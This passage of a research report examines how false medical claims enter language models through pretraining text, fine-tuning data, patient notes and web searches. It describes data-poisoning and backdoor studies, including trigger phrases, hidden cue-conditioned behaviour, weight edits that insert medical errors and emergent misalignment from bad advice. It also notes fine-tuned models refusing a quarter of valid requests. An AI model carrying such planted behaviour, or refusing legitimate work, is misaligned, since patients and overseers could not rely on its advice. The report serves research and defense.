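The part of the study closest to ordinary medical text used paragraphs from Wikipedia. Krestnikov consistently replaced names in half of the text, for example by changing every "France" to "Japan". The models then favoured the original version of new paragraphs over the altered one in 46% to 49% of cases, so they again showed no preference for the truth.

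Medicine differs from both experiments in ways that could make the truth easier or harder for a model to learn. A true medical statement fits with a great deal of other text, such as physiology textbooks and trial reports, which might make it easier to predict than a myth. But nobody can work out from the words "magnet" and "arthritis" whether the treatment works, whereas the correct solution to an equation follows from the equation. A model might therefore have less information for telling true claims from false ones in medicine. Researchers would need to train models on medical claims with controlled frequencies to find out which effect is stronger.

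The consistency of medical myths gives developers another reason to begin with a filter for well-known false claims.

### Subjects with few documents

A few false pages make little difference on a common subject, but they may be most of the training text about a rare disease. Suppose, with invented figures, that each page on a subject has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, and that all wrong pages make the same error. The chance that most of the pages are wrong is then 10% with one page, 2.8% with three, and about 0.03% with 11. Websites often copy from one another, so 11 pages may provide much less protection than these figures suggest.

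Bixonimania, an illness that researchers invented, is an extreme case. Before the fake reports appeared, nobody had any reason to write that the illness didn't exist, so nearly all of the first pages about it would have treated it as real. A crawl at that point would have collected a handful of documents with a support ratio close to 100%.

Models also invent more false claims about rare subjects, as Kalai and Vempala's result implies. A model that has seen the right dose of a rare drug only once may write a plausible but wrong number instead.

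An error can also be easier to correct when few documents discuss the topic. Dolma contains an estimated 330 documents in favour of magnet therapy for arthritis and 170 against it. Adding 200 accurate documents would lower the share in favour from 66% to 47%. The same addition would barely change the share for vaccines and autism, where more than 100,000 documents already reject the myth.

### The bromide case

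A model can also cause harm by repeating something true in a context where it doesn't apply. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes the best-known recent case, in which a 60-year-old man replaced the salt in his diet with sodium bromide, a toxic salt he bought online.

A man had read that table salt (sodium chloride) was bad for him. He found plenty of advice on cutting out sodium but none on chloride, and he decided to try cutting out chloride himself. He consulted ChatGPT and read that bromide can replace chloride. After three months on sodium bromide, he went to an emergency department and told staff that his neighbour was poisoning him.

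He had no history of mental illness, but within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and doctors placed him under an involuntary psychiatric hold. His blood appeared to contain too much chloride, which he had been avoiding, because bromide can register as chloride on the hospital's test. A separate test found 1,700 mg of bromide per litre of blood, more than 200 times the normal upper limit. He recovered over three weeks in hospital with fluids and a temporary course of antipsychotics, and was still well two weeks later.

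Nobody knows exactly what answer ChatGPT gave him. Eichenberger and colleagues did not see the conversation, and they infer from the dates that he used a version based on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They think the suggestion to swap chloride for bromide probably concerned another purpose, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. Their test shows that ChatGPT could give such an answer, but it doesn't establish that the man received one.

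The model probably suggested bromide because of how often different kinds of text appear in its training corpus. If a question about replacing chloride doesn't mention food, the text that best matches it comes from chemistry or cleaning, where bromide can be a reasonable answer. The model may have continued that kind of text correctly, whereas a doctor would have asked what the chloride was for. As with the tetracycline recommendation for a pregnant patient, fact-checking the source page would not have prevented the answer.

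After the case became public, OpenAI referred a reporter to its terms, which say its services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*. The terms do not help users who think they are asking about nutrition or chemistry.

Newer chatbots seem to handle this question better. In *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, Illingworth asked four chatbots this question in October 2026, along with five common health questions. None suggested bromide, but he found that the answers left things out in ways a user wouldn't notice. The test was informal, and he couldn't reproduce the man's exact wording because nobody has it. Developers have also had more than a year to learn about this case, so the result is weak evidence of how chatbots handle other substances that are safe in one setting and poisonous in another.

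### Race-based medicine

Some false medical claims come from the profession itself. In 1999, researchers published an equation that estimates how well a patient's kidneys filter blood from factors including age, sex, race and the level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle. It gave Black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same test results, on the grounds that Black people have more muscle on average. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* calls this reasoning a misconception without evidence and blames it for decades of overestimated kidney function in Black patients. If the estimate is too high, a doctor may miss kidney disease or refer a patient for a transplant too late.

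Kidney specialists dropped race from the recommended equation for kidney function in 2021. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* reports that American and European lung societies followed with race-neutral equations for lung function in 2023. By then, textbooks, journal articles and online calculators had been repeating the older equations for many years. A corpus filter that favours respected medical sources would keep most of this text. The error is also consistent, because every copy of an equation contains the same number.

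In 2023, researchers put nine questions about race-based medicine to four commercial models, five times each. All four repeated debunked claims in at least some answers. Wording again made a difference, with the models giving race-free answers when asked how to calculate lung capacity but race-based ones when the question mentioned a Black man or woman. Another model, Med-PaLM 2, later answered the same nine questions. According to *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases*, it rejected the false premises about brain size and lung capacity, but some of its other answers still had problems of the kind found in 2023.

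A model can also apply a racial adjustment without stating it. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, looked for one by asking three models to estimate the kidney function of 20,000 simulated patients from their age, sex, creatinine and race. They then fitted the standard kidney formula to the answers, which has the form

estimate = baseline × creatinine terms × age term × (sex factor if female) × (race factor if Black)

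A race factor of 1 means race makes no difference, all else being equal. The factor is 1.159 in the race-based equation from 2009, and it was 1.153 for GPT-4, 1.227 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.008 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4 estimated kidney function about 15% higher for Black patients than for otherwise identical white patients, almost exactly as the old equation did. GPT-4's adjustment would raise a correct estimate of 56 to about 65, past a common threshold of 60 for diagnosing chronic kidney disease.

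GPT-4's factor closely matches the one in the 2009 equation, which is fairly strong evidence that the model inherited the error, because a model would be unlikely to invent nearly the same number. Claude's factor is closer to 1.212, the value in an older equation. All three models are now outdated, though, and Gemini's result shows that even a model of that period could largely avoid the adjustment.

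The older 1.212 factor also survives in a benchmark that tests models on clinical calculations, according to a review of its formulas in *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (2026). A model that followed current guidance would lose marks on questions where the two equations give different results, and a developer who trained a model for a high score would teach it the older equation.

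Tests of newer models have mostly looked for unequal treatment. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) studied pain because false beliefs about it are common among people. In one earlier study they cite, half of the white medical students and junior doctors surveyed held false beliefs about how Black and white bodies differ, and those who did rated a Black patient's pain lower. GPT-2 and GPT-3 also treated patients differently by race and gender.

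Young and Matthews gave 17 newer models the same cases, changing only the patient's race and sex, which were either stated directly or implied by a name. After correction for the number of tests, none of the 1,386 comparisons in the main panel showed a statistically significant difference. Pain ratings for all groups were equivalent to within one point on a scale of 0 to 10.

The evidence on opioids is weaker, since one of the two studies in the paper couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. Answers varied far more between models than between patients. Depending on the model and its settings, the same white male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of answers, so a model can prescribe badly even if it treats every group equally.

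*Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* reports similar results for diagnoses based on text. GPT-5's accuracy did not differ significantly by race. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash together showed four significant differences, all small. The study made 108 such comparisons across the three models, so chance alone would produce about five significant differences on average.

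Models do much worse when they have to choose the patient's race themselves. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) had two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, write 36,000 descriptions of patients with 18 conditions, and compared the patients with US disease statistics. The share of at least one racial group was off by more than 20% for 14 of the conditions (78%) with o3-mini and 16 (89%) with DeepSeek-R1. Both models greatly overrepresented Black patients in conditions such as lupus and high blood pressure. According to Flinders University's *New AI models still reproduce racial and gender stereotypes in medicine*, GPT-4 had been off by that much in only 67% of conditions.

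This is expected of a model that reproduces its corpus. Textbook case descriptions often mention race when the patient fits the typical picture of a disease, so Black patients can make up a much larger share of lupus cases in writing than in clinics, even if every sentence in the textbooks is true. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning supports this explanation, because it referred to associations between diseases and groups without citing any figures.

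None of these newer tests repeats the nine questions from 2023. They suggest that recent models treat patients of different races more equally when the other details of the case are the same, but a model could pass all of them and still explain the old kidney equation to a student who asks for it.

### How few documents can change a model

The false text discussed so far mostly comes from people who believed it or wanted to sell something. In data poisoning, someone plants text to change the model. In 2025, Anthropic (the developer of Claude), the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute studied how much planted text this takes.

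The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. About 250 planted documents were enough to change the behaviour of all four sizes, while 100 were not. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but changing its behaviour took no more planted documents. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens.

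However, the documents taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase, not to repeat medical falsehoods, and the models otherwise behaved normally. Ordinary text contains almost no other continuation for such a phrase, so gibberish is the most frequent one, however large the rest of the corpus is. This would explain why the effect depended on the number of planted documents rather than their share of the corpus.

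A claim about vaccines is different because the corpus already contains a lot of text on the subject, most of it accurate. We therefore can't infer from the figure of 250 how many documents it would take to change a medical answer. Anthropic also doesn't know whether the result holds for larger models, and reports that earlier researchers found more complex behaviours harder to plant. The planted text would still have to affect the model's answers after fine-tuning, although fine-tuning data can be poisoned too.

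The study shows that a developer can't dismiss bad text, such as the documents in Dolma that link vaccines to autism, just because it makes up a tiny share of the corpus.

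## Fine-tuning on medical data, good and bad

Developers fine-tune a model before patients use it, and they can use this stage to teach it to reject a myth it learned from its corpus. A fine-tuning set is small enough for people to check much of it, but its small size also makes each error count for more. A hundred wrong examples make up 2% of a set of 5,000, a far larger share than the vaccine myth has in Dolma.

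### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning seems to change how a model uses stored facts more than it changes the facts themselves. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B before and after fine-tuning. They gave each model a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and replaced its internal activity, one piece at a time, with the activity from a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France". If a replacement moved the model's output towards "true", that place in the network carried information about the fact. In the Llama models, the maps of these places before and after fine-tuning correlated at about 0.98 or higher.

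Fine-tuning also had little effect on the pattern of activity that separates true statements from false ones, but it changed the pattern that separates refused requests from answered ones much more. A developer can therefore change when a model refuses while leaving most of its stored claims in place. However, Du and colleagues found that fine-tuning adds some new representations of facts, and they tested simple statements about things like cities and numbers, not medical claims.

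*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a widespread view that fine-tuning mainly draws out what a model learned in pretraining. It also cites studies in which forcing new facts into a model during fine-tuning increased hallucination.

A model trained to answer that magnetic bracelets do not relieve arthritis will probably give this answer to similar questions, but it could still repeat the myth when a user asks for a product description. This may be one reason medically adapted models still supported disputed claims in 17% of their answers to direct questions.

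Fine-tuning can greatly improve how a model handles false premises. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested five models with requests such as "Tell me why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol", which are two names for the same drug. The models could match such names almost perfectly, yet GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini complied with all 50 requests. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B on 300 such requests, each paired with a clear refusal. On 100 new requests about cancer drugs, GPT-4o mini's refusals rose from 12 to 100, and 79 of them gave the right reason. Llama 3 8B's refusals rose from 30 to 99, and 70 gave the right reason.

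The models already had the knowledge they needed and only had to learn to use it. The same training would probably help less with a myth that a model accepts even when the question is neutral. Another drawback is that one fine-tuned model fulfilled only 15 of 20 reasonable requests and the other only 12. Chen and colleagues consider this a good balance because the models explained their refusals, but a clinician would find a tool that refuses a quarter of valid requests hard to use. Twenty requests are too few for a precise estimate.

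### Building and checking a medical training set

A medical fine-tuning set usually consists of instructions, inputs and model answers. *How to Design, Create, and Evaluate an Instruction-Tuning Dataset*, a tutorial for clinicians by Nazar, Nazar and colleagues (2025), gives an example in which the input asks whether metoprolol is a beta-blocker or an antiplatelet drug, and the answer is "Beta-blocker". Experts can write all the examples, a language model can generate them, or experts can write a few and have a model generate more. The developers of AlpaCare, a medical model, expanded 167 expert examples into more than 52,000 this way, so a model wrote over 99% of the set.

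In their tutorial, Nazar and colleagues recommend training reviewers on shared guidelines, having them score a trial sample, and measuring how well they agree before the final scoring. Reviewers should judge both clinical soundness and possible harm. Nazar and colleagues also advise developers to record which model generated each example and to keep the dataset current. They note that most studies evaluate the finished model's answers instead of the data used to train it.

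*MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) documents this process for a current family of medical models. The dataset has 533,888 examples. Some come from seven public question sets, and others are new questions in the same style. The rest are short patient cases, modelled on cases that clinicians had written to cause models to make mistakes, and questions based on 14,192 clinical guidelines. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b wrote the new questions and all the answers.

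Four clinicians rewrote the instructions for generating the questions. Their review led the developers to drop low-quality guideline sources and wording that assumed an American setting. The clinicians also narrowed an instruction against "outdated" treatments, because an older treatment may be the right choice where resources are limited. Removing treatments based on age alone would delete good advice for those settings.

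The developers gave gpt-oss-120b eight attempts at each question that had a reference answer and dropped the question if the model never reached that answer. This removed about 8% of the multiple-choice questions. But the same model had also supplied the reference answers for the new questions, so a false claim it had learned could pass the check. The open-ended questions and patient cases had no reference answers, so they were not checked this way.

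One clinician read 60 examples from an early version and rejected 10 (16.7%). Because the sample was small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 28%. The developers then regenerated answers that had been cut off and tightened the rule on reference answers, so the final set may be better. They also had two other models check 200 examples from each part of the set. These models flagged 10% to 12% of the examples, but found only three of six factual errors and one of four hallucinations.

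People could instead check the full set themselves. At two minutes per example, this would take about 17,800 hours, or a year's work for nine people. A large company could realistically do this, and it is far less work than reviewing a pretraining corpus.

Keeping such a set current is harder. MeditronFO's guidelines come from a collection that an earlier project assembled in 2023, so they can't include the 2024 hepatitis B guideline, which lowered the treatment threshold. A developer could label each example with its source guideline, edition and date, then replace the affected examples when a new edition appears. Repeating the fine-tuning from the original model would be safer than training the fine-tuned model further on the new examples, because a model can retain both versions of a disputed fact.

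Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues released their data and code, so other teams could make these replacements. Outsiders can't do the same for Google's MedGemma 1.5, because although anyone can download the model, it was trained partly on private hospital data. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), Google's developers removed two public sets of questions about medical images because of possible quality problems. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) says the model is not meant for deployment without further clinical fine-tuning, so a hospital that wants to use it needs its own checked dataset.

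The MeditronFO data improved the models on some tests. Apertus-70B, the largest, rose from 39% to 49% on HealthBench, which scores open-ended answers against criteria written by physicians. About half of that gain came from longer answers; adjusted for length, the scores were 36% and 40%. Four of the six models also became much worse at following precise instructions. Neither HealthBench nor the instruction-following test measures whether a model has stopped repeating a particular false claim.

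### What wrong medical examples do

Fine-tuning on wrong examples can change a model's medical advice while barely changing its exam scores. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several models on answers to real patient notes. One version of each model learned from sound answers, and another from answers that discouraged vaccination or recommended dangerous drug combinations or unnecessary tests. The table shows how often two of the models made each recommendation for about 200 patients.

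| Recommendation | GPT-4o: original | GPT-4o: sound data | GPT-4o: wrong data | Llama 2 70B: original | Llama 2 70B: sound data | Llama 2 70B: wrong data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | 88% | 99.5% | 20% | 8% | 87% | 2% |
| Dangerous drug combination | 1% | 0.5% | 60% | 1% | 1% | 81% |
| CT scan | 64% | 75% | 92% | 58% | 40% | 81% |
| MRI scan | 30% | 46% | 97% | 34% | 19% | 84% |

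Fine-tuning on sound medical data greatly improved Llama 2's performance on vaccination. Fine-tuning on sound data also made GPT-4o recommend more scans, so even good examples can have effects that developers should check.

GPT-4o scored 79% on the MedQA exam questions after fine-tuning on the wrong vaccination data and 82% after fine-tuning on the sound data. On the other two tasks the scores differed by about one point, and on scans the model trained on wrong data scored higher. A hospital that relied on exam scores would not notice that the model had begun to advise against vaccines.

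The harm grew with the share of wrong examples, and Yang and colleagues conclude that a substantial share is necessary to cause it. A small share can be enough for other kinds of behaviour. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 examples, of which 0.5% to 2% were bad. Depending on the set, the bad examples contained compliant answers to harmful requests, criticism of a politician or insecure code.

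Larger models generally learned the bad behaviour faster. After five passes through the data, the fitted trend implies that a model with 72 billion parameters would score about 0.24 higher for harmful answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, than one with 1.5 billion. For political bias the difference would be about 0.15. The trend for insecure code was not statistically significant. The larger versions of Gemma 2, however, seemed less susceptible than the smaller ones. Yang and colleagues saw no clear difference between Llama 2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable to wrong medical data, but their size doesn't protect them.

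The two studies probably differ on the share of wrong examples needed because the other examples in their sets differed. Yang's correct examples covered the same medical tasks as the wrong ones and competed with them. In two of Bowen's three sets, the other examples were text from books, which didn't give the models better answers to the same questions. If a medical set contains 100 wrong examples about a drug and no correct ones, 4,900 correct examples on other topics may not help.

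Bowen's political set represents a company that unintentionally collects articles leaning to one side. None of Bowen's data was medical, but a medical developer could easily make the same mistake by taking most of the examples on back pain from surgeons.

### Bad medical advice and behaviour outside medicine

Training on wrong medical advice can also make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 questions and answers about health, and did the same for law, car maintenance and other fields. The model behaved normally after training on correct answers, but after training on wrong ones it began to give malicious or unethical answers to other questions. For example, a version trained on bad car advice suggested bank robbery to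 a user who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones, and reviewers are more likely to miss them.

Wang and colleagues think that fine-tuning teaches the model a character as well as a set of answers. The pretraining data includes text by and about many kinds of people, some of them malicious. Bad advice is more likely to come from a malicious character, so fine-tuning on it strengthens that character, including its other habits. To test this, the team searched GPT-4o's internal activity for patterns that grew stronger after fine-tuning on bad advice. One pattern was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced them.

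The team then mixed correct and subtly wrong health answers, keeping the total at 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers were wrong. At 5%, the model passed the behaviour test, but the internal pattern was already stronger. A developer with access to the model's internals might therefore notice a problem before its answers change. For comparison, the clinician who checked the early MeditronFO examples rejected 16.7%, though not all of the rejected examples gave wrong advice.

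Open models show the same effect. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 of them on reckless medical advice, and all 12 became misaligned. With insecure code, this happened in 28% of the training runs. Larger models were affected more, with a correlation of 0.90 between size and the drop in alignment.

But these tests partly overlap with the training. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that their questions about harm and safety are close in meaning to reckless medical advice. About ten of the 44 questions that Wang and colleagues used were about health, so bad answers to those are unsurprising. TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, provides better evidence of spread, because seven of the 12 open models became less truthful on it.

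Stopping the training early often prevented this loss of truthfulness but not the misalignment, which appeared after about 39% of the medical training. The models were also learning to give reckless advice, and no clinical developer wants a model that has learned even some of it, so finding the bad examples is a better remedy than stopping early.

Some examples of bad advice contribute far more to a model's misalignment than others. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and about 45% of its test answers were then misaligned. They estimated how much each example contributed and retrained the model without some of them. Removing a random fifth changed almost nothing, and removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate only to about 40%. As few as 5% of the examples, or about 295, could produce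 as much misalignment as the full set. If the same is true of medical advice, a review that catches most of the bad examples may still leave enough to cause harm.

Filtering the pretraining data may not protect a model from bad fine-tuning data either. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that four models pretrained on different text, some filtered and some not, all became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice. The filter targeted writing about AI, so the result doesn't show what a filter for medical errors would do.

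Other results are more reassuring. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes two small models fine-tuned on half bad medical advice and half ordinary conversation, and neither showed significant misalignment. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on correct health advice. After 35 steps, only 0.5% of its answers were misaligned.

### When clean data strengthens bad data

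Adding good examples usually weakens the effect of bad ones, but it can also strengthen it. In an experiment in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026), a model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned only on these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary number lists for other users to the training data, the copy answered 72% of test questions from "Michael" in German and none from anyone else.

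Their explanation is that the 5,000 lists always combine a task (continuing numbers) with a cue (the name). Nothing in the data shows which of the two goes with German, and training mostly links it to the task. Ordinary questions don't involve that task, so no German appears. The added lists have the same task without German, which leaves the name as the only explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple statistical model:

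share of the behaviour learned = 1 ÷ (1 + *c*/*b* + *c*/(*a* + *qn*))

Here *b* is the number of bad examples, *n* is the number of clean ones, and *q* measures from 0 to 1 how closely the clean examples resemble the bad ones. The constants *a* and *c* reflect how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. With illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the result is 3% for the 5,000 bad examples alone and 76% after adding 100,000 closely matching clean ones. If the clean examples are unrelated (*q* = 0), the result stays at 3%.

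The effect also occurred without a model-written source. When the bad examples contained outdated bird names, adding current bird names raised the share of answers in a 19th-century style from 8% to 72%. When the bad examples showed cheating on tasks, adding clean data raised the rate of misaligned answers from 7% to 16%, but only when the model was given the instruction that had accompanied the cheating.

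None of these experiments used medical data, and the language models were small. But a medical dataset could have the same structure by accident. For example, all the faulty examples might come from one hospital whose notes begin with a distinctive heading, and the sound ones from elsewhere. The model might then learn to give bad advice only when it sees that heading, and a test without the heading would not reveal the problem. Training a trial model on that hospital's examples alone might not reveal it either. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such source-specific features before mixing the data, though they have not tested this.

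This also makes the result with ordinary conversation less reassuring, because the test may not have included the cues that would bring out the bad behaviour. It contrasts with Anthropic's study of planted pretraining documents, in which the amount of clean text made little difference.

### Editing or erasing a single false claim

A developer who finds one false claim in a trained model may want to correct it without retraining the model. Editing methods treat a fact as a link between a subject and an attribute, such as a drug and its use, and change the small part of the network that seems to store that link.

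In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) edited about 1.1% of a model's weights to insert medical errors, and tested the method on 1,025 false biomedical statements. The edit made the false statement much more probable, even when the researchers reworded the prompt. The model still predicted ordinary text as well as it had before. A general test can easily miss such a local change because almost none of its questions concern the altered fact.

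The same precision would be useful for replacing a myth with a correct statement. But the edits had side effects. After the team inserted the claim that aspirin treats cancer, the model mentioned genes, cells and chemotherapy more often. A correction could likewise change what the model says about related subjects.

An edit may also fail to change a model's answers to questions that depend on the edited fact. Han and colleagues inserted false statements linked to 1,048 medical exam questions into Llama 3 8B, and its answers to only 36% of the questions changed. A corrected model might likewise state the new hepatitis B threshold when asked for it, yet still apply the old one to a patient. A guideline change often affects several linked facts, and the developer would have to find and edit each one.

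Han's team found that the false statements lasted through a conversation. We can't tell from this whether a correction would survive further fine-tuning.

Unlearning methods train a model to lose certain knowledge without replacing it. Unlearning the claim that magnets relieve arthritis does not teach a model that trials found no benefit, so the model may invent an answer. It might also become worse at recognising the myth in a patient's question.

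Fine-tuning can restore knowledge that a model has unlearned. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, a model that had unlearned medicine relearned it from far less medical text than a model never trained on medical tokens needed to learn it. The experiment covered a whole subject, so it doesn't measure how readily a single false claim would return. A developer who has removed a false claim through unlearning should still test for it after any later fine-tuning, including a hospital's fine-tuning on its own notes.

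## False claims that arrive through notes, questions and web pages

A model trained only on true text could still give a patient a false answer, because its answer also depends on the user's question and often on a patient's record or pages from a web search. Training data filters don't check this text. If the model repeats a false claim from it as true, the answer contains an adopted error.

Pretraining encourages such errors. In most documents, later sentences agree with earlier ones, so a model learns to continue a text consistently with what came before. If a discharge note contains advice to drink cold milk for a bleeding oesophagus, a summary that repeats the advice is a more probable continuation than one that rejects it. Users usually want this behaviour. A patient may take an unusually high dose for a good reason, and a model that changed it to the most common dose in its corpus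 would be dangerous. A clinical model therefore has to copy details that are unusual but right and flag those that are wrong, even though the two may look alike in a note.

### One false recommendation in a patient's notes

Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested how often models accept false advice of this kind in a February 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Accounts of its size differ. *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from Mount Sinai, the researchers' hospital system, mentions nine models and more than a million prompts. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, an article on a healthcare management website, and the University of Nebraska Medical Center both give 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) also gives 20 models. The larger figures are probably right, since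 several accounts agree on them.

The researchers used three sets of text. For the first, they took real discharge notes from MIMIC, a database of hospital records, and two physicians added one made-up recommendation to each. For the second, physicians picked 140 false claims from more than 760 posts on public forums. For the third, physicians wrote and checked 300 short patient cases that contained misinformation.

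The neutral prompt asked the model to identify medically incorrect or fabricated information. Ten other versions added a logical fallacy to the same content, such as an appeal to authority (in an invented example, "a senior consultant recommends this") or to popularity ("everyone does this").

| Text | False content accepted with the neutral prompt | Framings that raised acceptance |
|---|---|---|
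| Discharge notes | Almost half | Appeal to authority, slippery slope |
| Forum posts | Much less than for discharge notes | None clearly |
| Short patient cases | Little | Appeal to authority, circular reasoning (slightly) |
| All three | Nearly a third | Appeal to authority, slippery slope |

More than half of the models accepted at least some of the made-up recommendations in discharge notes. Besides the cold milk, these included avoiding citrus fruit before laboratory tests and dissolving a laxative in hot water to "activate" it. Avoiding citrus fruit before a blood test is harmless, but a patient who treats bleeding with milk may delay going to hospital.

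Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior authors, concludes that how a claim is written influences these models more than whether it is correct. The results only partly support him, because the three sets differed in their claims as well as their style. Myths on forums are often well known, so training corpora probably contain rebuttals of them, whereas hardly anyone has rebutted the advice to drink cold milk for a bleeding oesophagus. Models also rarely accepted the misinformation in the short patient cases, although physicians had written those too. Length may matter, since a discharge note surrounds one false line with much correct information. To isolate the effect of style, researchers would have to put the same claim into a discharge note and a forum post.

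Most of the fallacies made models less likely to accept the false content, and an appeal to popularity lowered acceptance to about one in eight. This may be because phrases like "everyone knows" often accompany myths in training text, so the wording hints that a claim is false. The prompts may also have warned the models by naming the fallacy. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation* describes them as using "a named logical fallacy". Real users don't label their own bad arguments, so they may not get the same benefit.

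Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% of the false content on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%. The exceptions included a mid-sized model that had the lowest practical acceptance rate. Another model did not answer in the required format, which made its acceptance rate appear close to zero.

The researchers also ranked models by a robustness score, the geometric mean of two results. If we take these to be the share of false claims rejected and the share of fallacies correctly detected, the formula is

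robustness = √(false claims rejected × fallacies detected)

A model that rejects 90% of false claims but detects only 40% of fallacies would score 0.6, and one that achieves 65% on both would score 0.65. A hospital should prefer the first model for reading discharge notes, because naming a fallacy doesn't help the patient. The rate at which a model accepts false claims is therefore more useful than the combined score.

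The acceptance rate does not measure false alarms. Every prompt contained misinformation, so a model that flagged everything would have had a perfect rate of 0%, but a clinician would soon ignore a tool that objected to every recommendation in every note. Measuring false alarms would require also testing the models on notes without an inserted error.

The neutral prompt probably made the task easier than ordinary clinical work, because it included an instruction to look for errors. A doctor who wants a summary doesn't usually ask whether the note is true. If models miss almost half of the inserted errors when asked to find them, they may pass on more when asked only to summarise. But the average includes small models that a hospital might never use.

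### Requests that assume something false

A model may accept an unfamiliar recommendation simply because it lacks the information to reject it. Chen and colleagues' illogical drug requests rule out this explanation, because the models could identify which names belonged to the same drug.

Each request in the main test asked for a persuasive letter telling people that a brand-name drug had new side effects and that they should take the generic version instead, although the two are the same drug. The 50 drugs ranged from very common to rare in open training corpora. The GPT models wrote all 50 letters, Llama 3 8B wrote 47, and Llama 3 70B wrote 29.

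The team then added two kinds of hint to the prompt. The first was that the model could reject the request. With this hint alone, GPT-4 refused 32 of the 50 requests and GPT-4o refused 31, but the Llama models hardly changed. The second was an instruction to recall how the brand and generic names were related before answering. With both hints, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each refused 47 requests and gave the right reason. Llama 3 70B refused 46 and GPT-4o mini refused 31. Llama 3 8B mostly began to refuse without explaining what was wrong, which keeps the user from getting the letter but doesn't correct the misunderstanding.

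Chen and colleagues attribute the models' initial compliance to training that rewards helpfulness. A developer can easily include a general permission to refuse in every conversation. The reminder about drug names is less practical, because the developer would have to know in advance which fact each user has got wrong.

Fine-tuning avoids this problem. The team built 300 training examples by collecting the answers larger models gave when given both hints and pairing them with the original requests, without the hints. The fine-tuned models' refusals carried over to illogical requests about singers, writers and places. Training Llama 3 8B this way took less than an hour and would cost under $10 in rented computing.

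A request to suggest switching from a brand-name drug to its generic version can be reasonable, because a manufacturer may recall a contaminated batch of the brand-name drug while the generic remains safe. Ten of the 20 reasonable requests that the team used to check for excessive refusal were based on real recalls. A model that refuses all such requests would sometimes withhold a real warning. To tell real warnings from false ones, it would need current information about recalls, which it would usually have to search for.

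### From search results to a cited answer

Many chatbots search the web before they answer a health question. The system turns the question into a search query, and a search engine ranks the matching pages. The system then selects passages from a few of them, and the model writes an answer with links to its sources.

A false claim can survive all of these steps. Suppose a parent asks, "Can stem cells help with cerebral palsy?" A clinic that sells the treatment can put this exact question at the top of a page, which helps the page rank well, while a cautious scientific review may use more technical words and rank lower. If the system selects only the clinic's opening paragraph, it may leave out a disclaimer further down. The model may then shorten "some parents report improvements" to "stem cells can improve symptoms", and a link makes that sentence look as if someone had checked it.

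The same steps can turn an accurate page into a false answer. A hospital's page may describe the claims made for magnetic bracelets in one paragraph and reject them in the next. If the passage or the summary ends before the rejection, the reader gets the false claims with a link to the hospital as their source.

Researchers at Simon Fraser University in Canada measured which sources six chatbots use when asked about stem cells for Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy. The university's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) reports that 540 queries, made using five locations in Europe and North America, produced 5,025 links. Research institutions accounted for 49.1% of these, and government and other public institutions for only 3.7%. For-profit businesses that sell treatments to consumers accounted for 23.4%, or about 1,180 links.

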